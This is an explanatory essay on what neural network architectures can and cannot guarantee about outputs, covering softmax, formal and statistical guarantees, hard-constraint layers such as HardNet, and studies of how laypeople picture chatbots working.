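# Whether architectural constraints can guarantee properties of neural network outputs

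## What a neural network computes and what a guarantee about its output would be

A neural network is a mathematical function that turns one list of numbers into another through a long series of simple steps, mostly multiplications and additions. The networks behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models, which take in text and return a probability for every fragment of text that might come next. Engineers choose the series of steps in advance, and this fixed plan is the network's *architecture*. The numbers that the steps multiply by are its *weights*. A large model has billions of weights, which a training program sets by starting from random values and repeatedly adjusting them until the network's predictions fit a huge collection of examples.

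The architecture stays the same whatever values training gives the weights, so if a property of the output followed from the architecture alone, bad data or unlucky training could not break it. Some people conclude that a suitable architecture could guarantee good outputs. Others argue that the architecture of present language models makes certain flaws permanent. To judge either claim, we need to know what the architecture determines and what depends on the weights. We also need to know what "guarantee" means in it, because people use the word for several quite different kinds of statement.

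### One prompt from start to finish

*PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) uses the prompt "The Colosseum is in the city of" to show beginners how a language model produces text. A program first cuts the prompt into *tokens*, each of which is a whole word or a piece of one. In Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, "Colosseum" takes up four tokens. The network replaces each token with a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers (126 in Llama-3.1-405B). In each layer, an operation called attention combines the list at one position with the lists at other positions, and a second operation then reworks the result. The architecture restricts attention through *causal masking*, which lets a position draw only on itself and earlier positions.

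After the last layer the network computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. It does this at every position in the prompt, but the scores that matter here are those after the final "of". A function called *softmax* then converts the scores $z$ into probabilities:

$$\mathrm{softmax}_i(z)=\frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose the vocabulary held only three tokens, and "Rome" scored 2, "Paris" 1 and "banana" 0. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. Dividing each by that total gives probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. An exponential is always greater than zero, so no finite score, however low, produces a probability of exactly zero. Engineers often divide the scores by a number called the temperature before applying softmax, to make the distribution more or less peaked. A temperature of one half changes the probabilities to about 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016.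 The probability of "banana" is lower but still above zero, and *Sparse Communication via Mixed Distributions* (2021) explains that it would stay above zero at any other temperature too.

This results from using softmax, and a designer can use a different function. *From Softmax to Sparsemax* (2016) proposes a replacement that returns the probability distribution closest to the scores. For scores of 2, 1 and 0, it returns exactly 1, 0 and 0.

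The network outputs probabilities, and a separate step called *decoding* uses them to choose a token. One decoding rule always takes the most probable token and would answer "Rome" every time. Another draws at random in proportion to the probabilities and would answer "Paris" about one time in four. Many rules drop unlikely tokens before drawing. *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (2022) describes the common pattern, in which the program sets the probability of every token outside an allowed set to zero and rescales the rest. If "banana" is dropped from the example, the probabilities of "Rome" and "Paris" become 0.73 and 0.27. The decoding program then appends the chosen token to the prompt and runs the whole network again to get the next one.

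Nothing in this loop changes the weights, because training has ended by the time anyone types a prompt. Lin (2026) makes this point in *Six misconceptions about large language models* to rebut the idea that a chat assistant learns from each conversation. The parts that a product adds around the model do vary. They include hidden instructions, filters on inputs and outputs, search engines and other tools, and databases of stored text. The product as a whole is the *system*, and it can do things that the model alone cannot. Lin's example is GeneGPT, which connects a language model to public genetics databases. It scored 0.83 on a genomics test where models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44.

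### Four claims that people call guarantees

Write $f(x;\theta)$ for the output of a network with weights $\theta$ on input $x$. Write $P$ for a *specification*, an exact statement of the property that the output must have. The most ambitious claim covers every network that shares an architecture:

$$\text{for every } \theta \text{ and every } x,\quad f(x;\theta) \text{ satisfies } P$$

This is a *guarantee by construction*. *HardNet* (Min and Azizan, 2024) uses the phrase for networks whose final layer forces the output to obey given inequalities, and contrasts it with the more common approach of trying to prove something about one particular trained network.

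The usual approach is *formal verification*, which fixes the weights and proves that $f(x;\theta)$ satisfies $P$ for every $x$ in a stated range. A typical specification, and the main case in *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025), is that every input within a small distance of a given one receives the same label. The verifier, the program that attempts the proof, returns "true", "false" or "unknown". It is *sound* if it never returns "true" when the property fails, and *complete* if it always returns "true" when the property holds. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, because a verifier that always returns "unknown" is sound.

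A *statistical guarantee* limits how often a property fails on inputs drawn from a stated distribution, for example to at most one time in a hundred. Most published figures about language models are estimates of this kind of rate. They are much more useful to someone who will ask a model thousands of questions than to someone who will ask only one. *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a student, Bob, whose model scores 90% on algebra benchmarks and has told him that the answer to his problem is 42. The 90% is an average over the benchmark problems, and problems like Bob's might make up all of the 10% that the model gets wrong.

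A user may want to check a single output. Amit and colleagues define such a check as an exchange between the model and a simple, trustworthy program, which sends the model questions about its answer and then accepts or rejects it. The check is sound if, for every input and every wrong answer, the program accepts with at most a small probability $s$, even if the model has unlimited computing power and its replies are chosen to make the program accept. This bound doesn't depend on the model's average accuracy.

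This definition also includes a probability, which is easy to confuse with a failure rate. It comes from random choices that the checker controls, whereas the probability in a statistical guarantee depends on which inputs turn up, and these may differ from the ones expected. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, give the example of a conference organizer who has to decide whether a schedule is free of conflicts. If there are $J$ requirements and the organizer tests one of them at random, a bad schedule fails the test with probability at least $1/J$, whatever arguments the model that wrote it offers. With 200 requirements that can be as little as half a percent, so the organizer would do better to check all 200. Other tasks allow far stronger checks. *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework for Evaluating and Leveraging Verifiable Proof* (2026)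 describes six families of tasks for which the chance of accepting a false claim is below $2^{-23}$, about one in eight million.

A guarantee by construction gives everything that formal verification of one network could give for the same property, and a verified network has a failure rate of zero on any distribution within the stated range. A low failure rate implies neither verification nor a guarantee by construction. Checks on individual answers can still bound the failure rate. Amit and colleagues show that if a model's answers pass a check with probability $\beta$, and the check accepts a wrong answer with probability at most $s$, then the model is right with probability at least $\beta - s$.

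### The function, the program and the system

Each of these claims must also specify its subject. For example, whether "no token ever has probability zero" is true depends on what the claim is about.

The claim that every token gets a probability above zero is true of the mathematical function, but it can be false of the program that runs on a chip, because computers store numbers with limited precision. The smallest positive number in the common 16-bit format is about 6 in 100 million, according to *Accurate Computation of the Log-Sum-Exp and Softmax Functions* (Blanchard, Higham and Higham, 2019). A token whose score is 20 below the top one should get a probability of about 2 in a billion, which the chip rounds to zero in that format. The claim is usually false of the whole system, because decoding rules that drop unlikely tokens deliberately set their probabilities to zero.

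Szász and colleagues argue that existing verifiers prove statements about the function a network computes, while users run a program. The program's output can differ from the function's because, in computer arithmetic, adding the same numbers in a different order can give a different total. The order depends on the hardware and software and may even change between runs, so a proof about the function may not hold for the program. The gap between model and system is wider and gets less attention. Lin describes the case of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download. In the official app, filters on the company's servers interrupt or overwrite replies about topics such as the 1989 Tiananmen protests. A person who downloads the weights avoids those filters but still gets the refusals trained into the model. A guarantee can therefore hold for the app's replies and fail for the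 model's, or the reverse.

### The argument from random weights

There is a short argument, requiring almost no mathematics, that a neural network's architecture can guarantee less than one might hope.

A guarantee by construction holds for every setting of the weights, including the random weights that a network has before training. The guarantee therefore cannot depend on anything the network has to learn.

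The argument is close to a restatement of the definition, but it is useful because it easily becomes a test. To check a proposed guarantee, one can set the network's weights to random numbers and ask whether the property could fail. If it could, the architecture does not guarantee the property, and whatever maintains it in the finished model must come from the weights or from some other part of the system. Establishing a guarantee requires a proof, because a property that holds for a thousand random settings might still fail on the next.

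Softmax guarantees that the probabilities sum to one for any finite scores, because it divides each score's exponential by the sum of all the exponentials. It does not guarantee that the right token gets the larger probability. Random weights might give "banana" the score of 2 and "Rome" the score of 0, and the distribution would still be valid, with a probability of 0.67 for "banana" and 0.09 for "Rome".

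Causal masking passes as well, because softmax can output exactly zero when a score is minus infinity rather than finite. Attention uses softmax to decide how much each position contributes to another. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), which introduced the transformer architecture used in nearly all current language models, describes setting the scores of all later positions to minus infinity before applying softmax. The exponential of minus infinity is zero, so later positions contribute nothing, whatever the weights are. *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026) states as a proposition that the output at position $i$ depends only on the inputs at positions 1 to $i$. Changing "city" to "province" in the Colosseum prompt therefore leaves every number the network computes for "The Colosseum is in the" unchanged. This is a useful guarantee about where information can come from, but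 the weights determine whether the network uses the word "Colosseum" at all.

The third test case shows that "this network never states a falsehood" can be a guarantee by construction. The network's architecture discards the input and always returns "I don't know". *Why language models hallucinate* mentions such a model as one that makes no errors, and it would still make none with random weights, because its weights have no effect on its output. Min and Azizan give a numerical example, in which a network keeps its output below 1 by always returning the same number below 1.

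Both tricks work because the specification doesn't require the network to be informative. If it also required the network to name the right city for at least half of a list of landmarks, the guarantee would fail, since a network with random weights wouldn't manage it. Letting the network choose when to answer doesn't help. A model can abstain when it is uncertain, as OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* points out, but it has to learn to recognize those cases. The argument from random weights therefore doesn't rule out a guarantee of "never false", but it does rule out a guarantee of "never false and often informative" unless the information enters the network by some route other than training.

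### Knowledge that the network does not have to learn

The main objection is that an engineer can build knowledge into an architecture. The argument rules out guarantees that depend on learning, but the remaining guarantees need not all be as trivial as "the probabilities sum to one".

*Enforcing Analytic Constraints in Neural-Networks Emulating Physical Systems* (Beucler, Pritchard and colleagues, 2019) describes networks trained for climate modelling to imitate the rising and mixing of air in the atmosphere. Ordinary networks can do this accurately and still violate basic physics. Building known conservation laws into the architecture made the outputs obey them to within machine precision, with no loss of performance. A network of this design with random weights would make useless forecasts, but they would still obey the conservation laws, because the architecture enforces them and they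 do not have to be learned from data.

The knowledge can also be supplied while the network is running. The design in *Sample-Specific Output Constraints for Neural Networks* (2020) ends in a layer with no adjustable weights, which receives the constraint as an extra input. In one experiment the constraint was a triangle placed at random around the nose of a face, and the triangle could differ for every picture. *Constraint-Aware Decision Support for Tactical Air Mission Planning* (2026) applies Min and Azizan's layer to a choice among 8,640 possible courses of action. For each situation a separate procedure certifies some of these as acceptable, and the layer lowers the scores of all the others to a large negative number so that their probability becomes zero, presumably through rounding, since a finite score would otherwise leave a tiny probability. The guarantee holds for every input and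 every value of the weights. It does not cover whether the certified set contains the right courses of action. The paper states that the layer does not decide what goes into that set, so the layer will enforce any mistake in the certification.

In *Weight Agnostic Neural Networks*, Gaier and Ha (2019) searched for architectures that perform a task without trained weights. They gave every connection in a network the same value, tried several values, and kept the architectures that scored well. On a task that involves swinging a pole upright and balancing it, the best architecture averaged 515 with one random value shared by all its connections, while a conventional network tested the same way scored 7. Another architecture recognized handwritten digits with about 92% accuracy. These results suggest that the wiring itself contained a good part of the solution.

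The wiring alone did not guarantee a good score. When Gaier and Ha gave each connection its own random value instead of one shared value, the pole-balancing score fell from 515 to 57, against 932 for the same wiring with trained weights. *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?* (2019) reports subnetworks that performed well inside networks of random weights, but each one depended on the particular random values in its network. Even the score of 515 depended on fitting the network to the task. The search kept whatever wiring did well, so the task shaped the architecture much as training would have shaped the weights.

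The line between architecture and weights is partly a matter of convention. An engineer could copy a finished model's weights into the architecture as constants, leaving nothing to train. Every property of that model would then count as a guarantee by construction, but nobody would know any more about its outputs than before. A proposed guarantee should therefore be judged by who supplied its content and in what form. For a conservation law or a triangle, a person can write down exactly what the output must satisfy. *Casper* (2026) starts from such constraints and aims for a layer that enforces them on top of any network, with no further engineering once someone has specified them. For "the answer is true", the specification would have to include the answers. An engineer can build in a table that says the Colosseum is in Rome, and the system will then never get that fact wrong, but the guarantee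 comes from the table and covers only the facts that somebody has entered.

### Verifiable and correctable

Where the architecture gives no guarantee, people tend to ask instead for the ability to check the output and the separate ability to fix the model when the check fails.

A system is *verifiable* for a given specification if the people who receive its outputs can run a check that accepts a bad output with at most a known small probability and accepts good outputs often enough to be useful. The check need not involve looking inside the model. Zhang and colleagues call this verifiability without transparency, meaning that the user decides from the claim and the evidence for it, without access to the computation that produced them. Whether a system is verifiable also depends on who is checking. Anyone can easily compare two entries in a schedule, but a long proof can exceed a reader's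 time or knowledge even when a computer could check it quickly.

A system is *correctable* if someone who finds a wrong output can change the system to remove the error without spoiling what it already did well. The change might be to the weights, the stored data, or a filter.

The models that Amit and colleagues describe are verifiable but not correctable in this sense. When the checking program rejects an answer, the user learns that the answer is almost certainly wrong or that the model has failed to prove it, but not how to repair the model. They say the user can generate another answer or find a better model. If the decoding rule always takes the most probable token, generating again will return the same answer, and the program will keep rejecting it.

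DeepSeek-R1 is close to the opposite case. Lin reports that outside groups changed the published weights, some by further training on factual answers to questions the model had refused, and that the modified versions refused less while keeping most of their ability to reason. So the fault could be corrected, at least in large part. But nobody has an exact specification of an uncensored answer to a political question, so there is no sound check to run on a single reply. The groups could measure the refusal rate of their versions on a list of test questions.

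## How lay and technical descriptions of the computation differ

Most people who catch a chatbot in a false statement know nothing about weights or softmax, but they have some idea of how it produced the answer. That idea could plausibly affect whether they think the problem can be fixed. Someone who believes the chatbot looked the answer up might want the entry corrected, while someone who believes it was only guessing might conclude that it will always make mistakes. There is good evidence that people hold such different ideas, but much weaker evidence that these ideas change what they consider fixable.

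### What Americans think a chatbot does

In August 2025 the Searchlight Institute, an American think tank, and the firm Tavern Research polled 2,301 American adults, weighting the answers to represent the country. They reported a margin of error of 3.2 percentage points. They asked what an AI system is actually doing when it responds to a prompt. According to *How do people think AI works?* (2026), which analyses the institute's public dataset, 45% answered that it looks up the exact answer in a database, 21% that it follows a script of prewritten responses, and 6% that a person in the background writes each reply. The remaining 28% chose the answer closest to the technical description, that the system uses patterns from its training to guess the next words.

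Regular users answered almost exactly like everyone else, with 44% choosing the database and 27% the guessing. Using a chatbot apparently doesn't teach people how it works, probably because a reply looks the same on the screen whatever process produced it. Answers about training were a little better. Asked how AI systems learn to write, 39% said that the systems read huge amounts of text. But 33% thought programmers wrote rules for writing and 23% thought people typed in answers to millions of questions, so more than half believed that people had entered the rules or answers by hand. About half (51%) knew that a "hallucination" is something the system made up, while 18% thought it meant that too many questions had overwhelmed the system.

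The 45% figure needs careful interpretation. Many chatbots now search the web or a company's documents before they answer, and a respondent who had seen one do so might reasonably pick the database as the nearest of the four options. That person would be wrong about the model but roughly right about the system. Even in such a system, though, the model composes the reply instead of copying an exact answer. The wording may also have led some respondents away from the correct option, since "guessing" is an odd word for a process they have found reliable. Lincroft and colleagues avoid the first problem in their own test questions by specifying a chatbot that cannot search the web or use other lookup tools.

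### "Just autocomplete" and the theories that experts hold

Lin calls ideas like these *folk theories*, meaning informal and often partial explanations that people use to make sense of a technology and decide how to treat it. A researcher can hold a folk theory alongside a good technical account, because "folk" describes the kind of explanation rather than the person's education.

Several of the best-known examples came from experts. "Stochastic parrots" began as shorthand for a broad critique of very large models, including where their data came from, the harms of synthetic text, and the models' lack of access to meaning. "A blurry JPEG of the Web" was an analogy with image compression. According to Lin, such phrases become folk theories when people take them out of the original argument and use them as a complete description of language models. Experts also often do the opposite and describe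 models in human terms. Lin cites research showing that this has become more common in computer science papers over time.

Lin finds the same confusions in scientific publishers' rules for authors. The Association for Psychological Science, for example, warns that language models can produce content that is "linguistically but not scientifically plausible". Lin objects that this treats fluency and scientific soundness as opposites and ignores any tools and checks used with the model. That seems a harsh reading, since the warning only describes what models can do, but it does give authors no way to distinguish a checked answer from an unchecked one.

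Technical training doesn't seem to fully prevent people from overestimating their understanding either. Lincroft and colleagues ran a workshop in which thirteen philosophy graduate students examined the intermediate computations of a language model. The participants who became less confident that they could explain how such models produce text had been the most confident at the start. One of them, who had a background in computer science, reported understanding "a lot less" than before. Lincroft and colleagues interpret this as people correcting an inflated view of what they knew.

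Lin draws four distinctions to sort out the confusions. Two of them are between the training objective and the finished product's behaviour, and between the probabilities a model has learned and the text that a decoding rule draws from them. In the Colosseum example, a user who sees "Paris" can't tell whether the model gave Paris the highest probability or the decoding program happened to draw it at a probability of 0.24. Always taking the most probable token would prevent the error in the second case but produce it every time in the first.

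Lin also distinguishes three places where information can sit: the weights, the text the model is currently processing, and storage outside the model such as logs, user profiles and document collections. If an assistant gives out a shop's old address, the address could have come from any of the three, and correcting it in one place leaves the other two unchanged. The last distinction is between doing a task competently and having beliefs or intentions. Lincroft and colleagues illustrate why this matters with a model that writes that it is 99% sure the Eiffel Tower is in Berlin. The same next-token process produces both "99%" and "Berlin", and no separate part of the model measured its confidence.

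The description "just autocomplete" is accurate about the first and longest stage of training, which rewards a model for predicting the next token, and about each run of the finished model, which produces only probabilities for the next token. It is incomplete as an account of what the product can do. Later training on examples of good answers and on human preferences changes the same weights, and therefore the probabilities. A program can also interpret the model's output as a command, carry it out, and put the result into the next prompt. Lin cites a test of up-to-date factual knowledge on which adding retrieved documents to the prompt improved GPT-4's accuracy by 32.6% to 49.0% compared with the same model without them. The model predicted tokens in both conditions, so the fact that it predicts tokens cannot explain the difference.

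"Just autocomplete" is one of six misconceptions on Lin's list. The others are that models give the average of the internet, that they only repeat their training data, that they remember everything or nothing about a user, that safety training is a removable filter on a neutral core, and that they either think like humans or understand nothing. Lin uses examples to argue for the consequences of each misconception, but does not measure how often people who hold one make the corresponding mistake.

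### The repair that goes with each description

In their test, Lincroft and colleagues give the example of a chatbot with no search tool that cites a nonexistent court case. The answer they mark as correct is that the model produced the citation by predicting likely text, the same way it produces true statements.

The model has no stored entry for the invented case. Someone who pictures the model as a database will expect to find a wrong entry, and will expect editing it to correct every answer that depends on it without changing any others. The database picture works better for facts that a model absorbed in training, such as the location of the Colosseum. Exactly what a model stores has become a legal question as well as an engineering one.

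Lincroft and colleagues' browser tool, *PatchLens*, shows how the location of the Colosseum can look like a record without being one. A learner enters the Colosseum prompt and an identically worded prompt about the Eiffel Tower. Clicking on a layer and a position displays the tokens closest to the numbers there. At layer 20, the numbers for "Tower" are closest to "France", and "Paris" ranks third. The learner then drags these numbers onto the last piece of "Colosseum" at the same layer, and the model completes the Colosseum prompt with "Paris" instead of "Rome".

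Lincroft and colleagues caution that the experiment shows only that this spot in layer 20 mattered for this pair of prompts, not that the model keeps the city there. The same information may exist elsewhere in the network, and a different pair of prompts may depend on a different spot. The change lasts for only one run. The weights stay the same, so the next person to ask about the Colosseum will get "Rome".

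The script is a simpler picture. It implies that somebody wrote the offending line and could have written a better one, so the repair is to rewrite it. This is accurate for some parts of a product, such as the fixed message that a filter puts in place of a blocked reply, but not for the invented court case, which no employee of the company wrote or approved. The 6% who imagine a person typing would presumably want to correct that person.

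The program that runs a language model can carry out every multiplication correctly and still produce the fictitious case. One of the learning objectives for *PatchLens* is to recognize that incorrect output is "a property of the generation mechanism, not a bug". People who know some programming may still think of it as a bug. In ordinary software, a programmer can often trace a fault to a few lines of code, change them, and run a test to confirm that the fault has gone. Comparing prompt injection, in which a model wrongly obeys text it was only supposed to read, with SQL injection, an older database attack, encourages some of the same expectation.

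Ordinary bugs occur in the software around language models. In an early version of Lincroft and colleagues' tool, prompts that ended with a blank space produced misleading results, and two people in the pilot lost confidence in the tool because of this. The developers fixed the bug by changing the program to clean up the spaces before running the model. Someone reporting a bad answer can't know in advance whether they have found this kind of bug or another kind of fault.

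People who think of a chatbot as a mind will try to teach it or argue with it. This can work within a conversation, because the correction becomes part of the text from which the model predicts its next reply. A new conversation won't include the correction unless the product has saved it and adds it to the new prompt. Asking the chatbot why it made a mistake is less useful than it seems, because the explanation is also predicted text, not a record of the computation that produced the mistake.

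When a chatbot apologizes after being corrected, the conversation can nevertheless feel repaired even though the model hasn't changed. Ammari, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *How students (really) use ChatGPT*, analysed 10,536 messages that 36 undergraduates had sent or received between December 2022 and January 2024. Apologies from ChatGPT predicted increased use in the following week more strongly than anything else they measured, including the successful completion of tasks. They suggest that students find it rewarding when the system acknowledges a failure and works with them to fix it. The finding is a correlation in a small group, and it doesn't show that any student thought the model had permanently learned from the correction.

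A model that predicts the next token can still give the right one a probability very close to 1, and its developers can change how often it does so. Calling the model "just autocomplete" can lead people to conclude that nothing can be fixed, because if every answer is a guess, any correction only replaces one guess with another. Some press coverage of OpenAI's paper on hallucination also made the problem sound unfixable. The autocomplete description does support the narrower conclusion that fixing one fictitious case will not stop the model from inventing others by the same process.

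An engineer working from the technical description would first ask which part of the system produced the fault, and would usually have several partial repairs available. The product could search a register of real cases and put the results into the prompt. A separate program could look up every citation and block the ones it can't find. The company could train the model further to abstain when it is uncertain, but Lin points out that this changes the weights that also hold the model's knowledge and skills, so someone has to test whether other behaviour has changed too.

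Another option is to change how people work with the model. Lin describes a 2024 randomized trial in which doctors with access to GPT-4 scored only 2 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than doctors without it, although GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher. In a later trial with the same cases, the doctor and the model made separate assessments before the model combined them. Accuracy was 82% to 85%, compared with 75% for doctors using conventional resources.

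After the American lawsuit *Mata v. Avianca* exposed citations that a chatbot had made up, several courts issued orders about the use of AI in legal filings. Lin notes that some of these orders regulate AI use in general and do not address the risk of fabricated sources. Requiring a lawyer to disclose that she used a chatbot does not establish whether the cases she cites exist.

### Testing whether descriptions matter

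The links between descriptions and repairs in the court case example are inferences about what a reasonable person would expect. To test whether people reason this way, researchers would have to change the description and see whether views about repair change with it. A few experiments have changed the description, but they did not measure views about repair.

Lincroft and colleagues recruited 61 people with no formal background in AI and randomly assigned each to one of two teaching tools. Thirty-two used *PatchLens*, and 29 used Transformer Explainer, an interactive diagram of the parts of a small language model. Everyone then answered thirteen multiple-choice questions. The *PatchLens* group got 7.44 right on average and the Transformer Explainer group 8.66. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 2.78 fewer correct answers with *PatchLens* to 0.34 more, so the result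 is inconclusive, though it rules out a large advantage for *PatchLens*. Participants took no test beforehand, and every group used a tool, so the scores don't measure how much either tool taught.

Two of the thirteen questions directly concern the database picture. One asks about the invented court case, and its wrong options include a bad entry in a stored database and a temporary glitch. *PatchLens* users did better on this question by less than five percentage points. The other asks what a chatbot without lookup tools did when its answer turned out to be correct. *PatchLens* users had one of their lowest scores on this question and trailed the other group by a wide margin. People may find it easier to accept that a model made up a false answer than that it produced a true one without looking anything up. But this is a single question in a small study, and Lincroft and colleagues did not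 test individual questions for significance.

It is also unclear how people use such knowledge. Lincroft and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Puppart and Aru in which a short lesson on how ChatGPT works and where it fails did not stop people from accepting its wrong recommendations, and made them ignore more of the right ones. They also cite a 2026 study by Clerc and colleagues in which a two-hour workshop made students better at judging whether ChatGPT's responses were accurate. Both studies concern whether people trust an answer, not whether they think someone could correct the system that gave it.

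Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) varied the description more directly in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*. They randomly assigned 470 American adults without specialist knowledge to watch one of three short videos or no video. The *machine* video explained how language models generate text, the *tool* video explained which tasks they suit, and the *companion* video presented them as possible social partners with intentions of their own. Participants then rated how far language models possess each of 40 mental capacities, on a scale from 1 to 7. Ratings averaged 2.76 in the companion group and 2.40 in the others. The gap was larger for cognitive capacities such as remembering and reasoning (5.00 versus 4.47) and for emotional ones (2.15 versus 1.62). A second study of 604 people nine months later found the same effect.

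So a video of less than five minutes can push people towards seeing a language model as having a mind. It is hard to say whether it also changes their views about repair, because only two of the questions were even loosely related to the subject. One asked how confident participants were that they could write code to modify a language model if they had the necessary training, and the groups did not reliably differ. The other asked how confident they were in getting a language model to do what they want. The tool group averaged 5.39 and the machine group 5.15, against 4.70 for people who saw no video. This is some evidence that a less human-like description makes people feel more in control. But both questions are about the participant's own abilities, and a person could have no confidence in her own coding and still be sure that the company's engineers could fix the problem.

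In the second study, participants also answered eight difficult factual questions with the help of prewritten replies from a fictitious model. Chen and colleagues made half of the replies contradict themselves. Overall, people agreed with the model about three quarters of the time, whichever video they had seen. The machine group agreed with 57% of the contradictory replies, compared with 62% across all participants. An accurate description may therefore help people notice that something is wrong, which they must do before they can ask for a repair.

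Rapp, Di Lodovico and Di Caro (2025), in *How do people react to ChatGPT's unpredictable behavior?*, interviewed 20 people who used ChatGPT 3.5 and received replies that made no sense. Participants who had studied computer science or used language models consistently saw the replies as errors, while novices thought the model was producing them of its own accord. ChatGPT had seemed soothing and polite, but it began to seem to people like an obscure "alien" or a human-like being that might be hostile.

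These reactions could lead to different ideas about repair, since people report errors to the manufacturer but don't usually report a hostile being that way. But Rapp and colleagues did not assign anyone to be a novice, and people who choose to study computer science differ from others in many ways besides how they would describe a language model. People can also call a reply an error without describing the computation accurately. Regular users in the Searchlight poll were as likely as anyone to believe that answers come from a database, and a person who believes this can call a nonsensical reply an error and expect someone to fix the entry.

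Views about who is responsible also vary. In *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2025) showed 34 people pairs of chatbot replies, one manipulative and one neutral, in eleven scenarios. Participants blamed companies and developers, the model, or users for the manipulation, and often described the responsibility as shared or unclear. Someone who blames the model may be less likely to demand a change from the company. The study did not vary how participants understood the model, so it can't show where their views came from.

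None of these studies gave people different descriptions of the same model, showed them the same false answer, and asked what fixing it would involve, who could do it, and whether the error would return if the question were reworded. Most of the materials for such an experiment exist in the videos Chen and colleagues made and the court case question Lincroft and colleagues wrote. The 45% in the Searchlight poll is an estimate of how many Americans picture a lookup, but without this experiment we don't know how many of them would expect someone to be able to correct the entry.

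## Constraints built into the architecture

Suppose a network sets how many kilowatts go to each of two pumps on a circuit that can carry only 100 in total. The engineers know this limit before training starts, so they can train the network to stay within it or add a final step that makes it impossible to exceed.

Engineers who rely on training to keep outputs within a limit usually add a penalty to the loss, a number that measures how far the outputs are from the right answers. Training changes the weights to reduce the loss, and the penalty increases it whenever an output breaks the limit. In the version that Min and Azizan tested, the penalty is a constant times the square of the excess. Training may still leave a small excess if that makes the outputs more accurate overall. The penalty also applies only to the training inputs, so it may do little to keep the output within the limit for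 an input unlike any of them.

A final step that corrects the output is a hard constraint, and it gives a guarantee by construction.

### How HardNet corrects an output

Write $y$ for the network's raw output and $a^\top y \le b$ for the constraint. For the pumps, $a=(1,1)$ and $b=100$. If the raw output breaks the constraint, the shortest way back runs along the direction of $a$. Subtracting $t$ times $a$ from $y$ lowers $a^\top y$ by $t\|a\|^2$, so a step of $t=(a^\top y-b)/\|a\|^2$ removes the excess exactly. If there is no excess, the step should be zero. The function ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, covers both cases:

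$$\mathcal{P}(y)=y-\frac{a}{\|a\|^2}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(a^\top y-b)$$

If the layer receives (70, 50) from the network, the excess is 20 and $\|a\|^2$ is 2, so the layer subtracts 10 from each number and returns (60, 40). It returns (50, 30) unchanged.

The circuit no longer overloads, but both numbers may be wrong. Suppose the pumps needed 30 and 65. The raw output gave the first pump 40 too many and the second 15 too few. After the correction, the first has 30 too many and the second has 25 too few. The second pump's error grows, even though the pair as a whole is closer to the right answer. This formula always brings the pair closer when the right answer obeys the limit and the raw output doesn't.

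Other researchers had already used this formula for a single constraint. HardNet extends it to several constraints, which can change with the input $x$. The coefficients become the rows of a matrix $A(x)$, the limits become a list $b(x)$, and the requirement is $A(x)y\le b(x)$. Leaving out the $x$, the correction is

$$\mathcal{P}(y)=y-A^{+}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(Ay-b),\qquad A^{+}=A^\top(AA^\top)^{-1}$$

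Since $AA^{+}$ is the identity matrix, multiplying both sides by $A$ gives $A\mathcal{P}(y)=Ay-\mathrm{ReLU}(Ay-b)$. Each constrained quantity that exceeded its limit in the raw output is therefore set to that limit, and the others keep their values. A matching term handles lower limits.

The inverse of $AA^\top$ exists only if no row of $A$ is a linear combination of the other rows, so $A$ cannot have more rows than the network has outputs. Min and Azizan also assume that at least one output vector satisfies all the constraints.

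These conditions rule out some ordinary problems, including the pump example. If the network proposes (130, 10), the correction for the total gives (110, −10), but a pump can't use a negative amount of power. Requiring each number to be at least zero adds two rows to $A$. $A$ then has three rows for only two outputs, so $AA^\top$ no longer has an inverse.

### What the approximation theorem promises

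Ordinary neural networks are *universal approximators*, which means that for any continuous function on a bounded range of inputs, and any margin of error, some sufficiently large network stays within that margin. Min and Azizan prove that networks with their layer keep this flexibility for functions that obey the constraints. If the raw output is very close to a target that obeys the constraints, it can break them only slightly, so the correction is small and the corrected output is also close to the target.

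The theorem shows that good weights exist for a large enough network. It doesn't guarantee that training will find them or that the available data are enough to identify them. It also covers only targets that obey the constraints. If an engineer enters 90 instead of 100, the pumps will never get more than 90 in total, however much data the network is trained on.

### Results on curves, robots and optimization problems

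Min and Azizan compared their layer with a plain network, a network trained with a penalty, and DC3, an earlier method that corrects outputs through repeated small steps. In one experiment, the networks learned a curve between −2 and 2 from 50 points, all between −1.2 and 1.2, while the constraints covered the whole range. In another, the networks steered a simulated robot around two obstacles and were penalized for slow or wasteful driving.

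| Method | Curve: squared error | Curve: largest violation | Robot: cost | Robot: largest violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 1.85 | 3.16 | 422 | 157.6 |
| Penalty | 2.36 | 3.70 | 480 | 6.9 |
| DC3 | 1.15 | 2.31 | 480 | 6.9 |
| HardNet | 0.16 | 0 | 519 | 0 |

On the curve, HardNet had by far the smallest error and no violations. The constraints provided some information about the regions where it had no data. Training with the penalty produced a larger error and more violations than training without it. With the robot, HardNet had the highest cost of the four networks, because the others used less effort by violating the safety constraints. A conventional controller that never violated them had a cost of 948.

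The third experiment replaced a conventional optimization solver with a network, on problems with 100 variables and 100 constraints. HardNet's average result was within about 1.3% of the solver's, and it took 7 milliseconds instead of 1,182. The plain network violated all 50 of the equations it was supposed to satisfy, which is how it appeared to beat the true optimum by a wide margin.

### More constraints than outputs

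*CAffNet* (Zhao, Lee and colleagues, 2026) removed the restriction on the rows of $A$. Its layer keeps the raw output if it is valid. Otherwise, for each group of constraints no larger than the number of outputs, the layer moves the raw output to a point where every constraint in the group is exactly at its limit. It then discards any point that breaks another constraint and returns the remaining point closest to the raw output.

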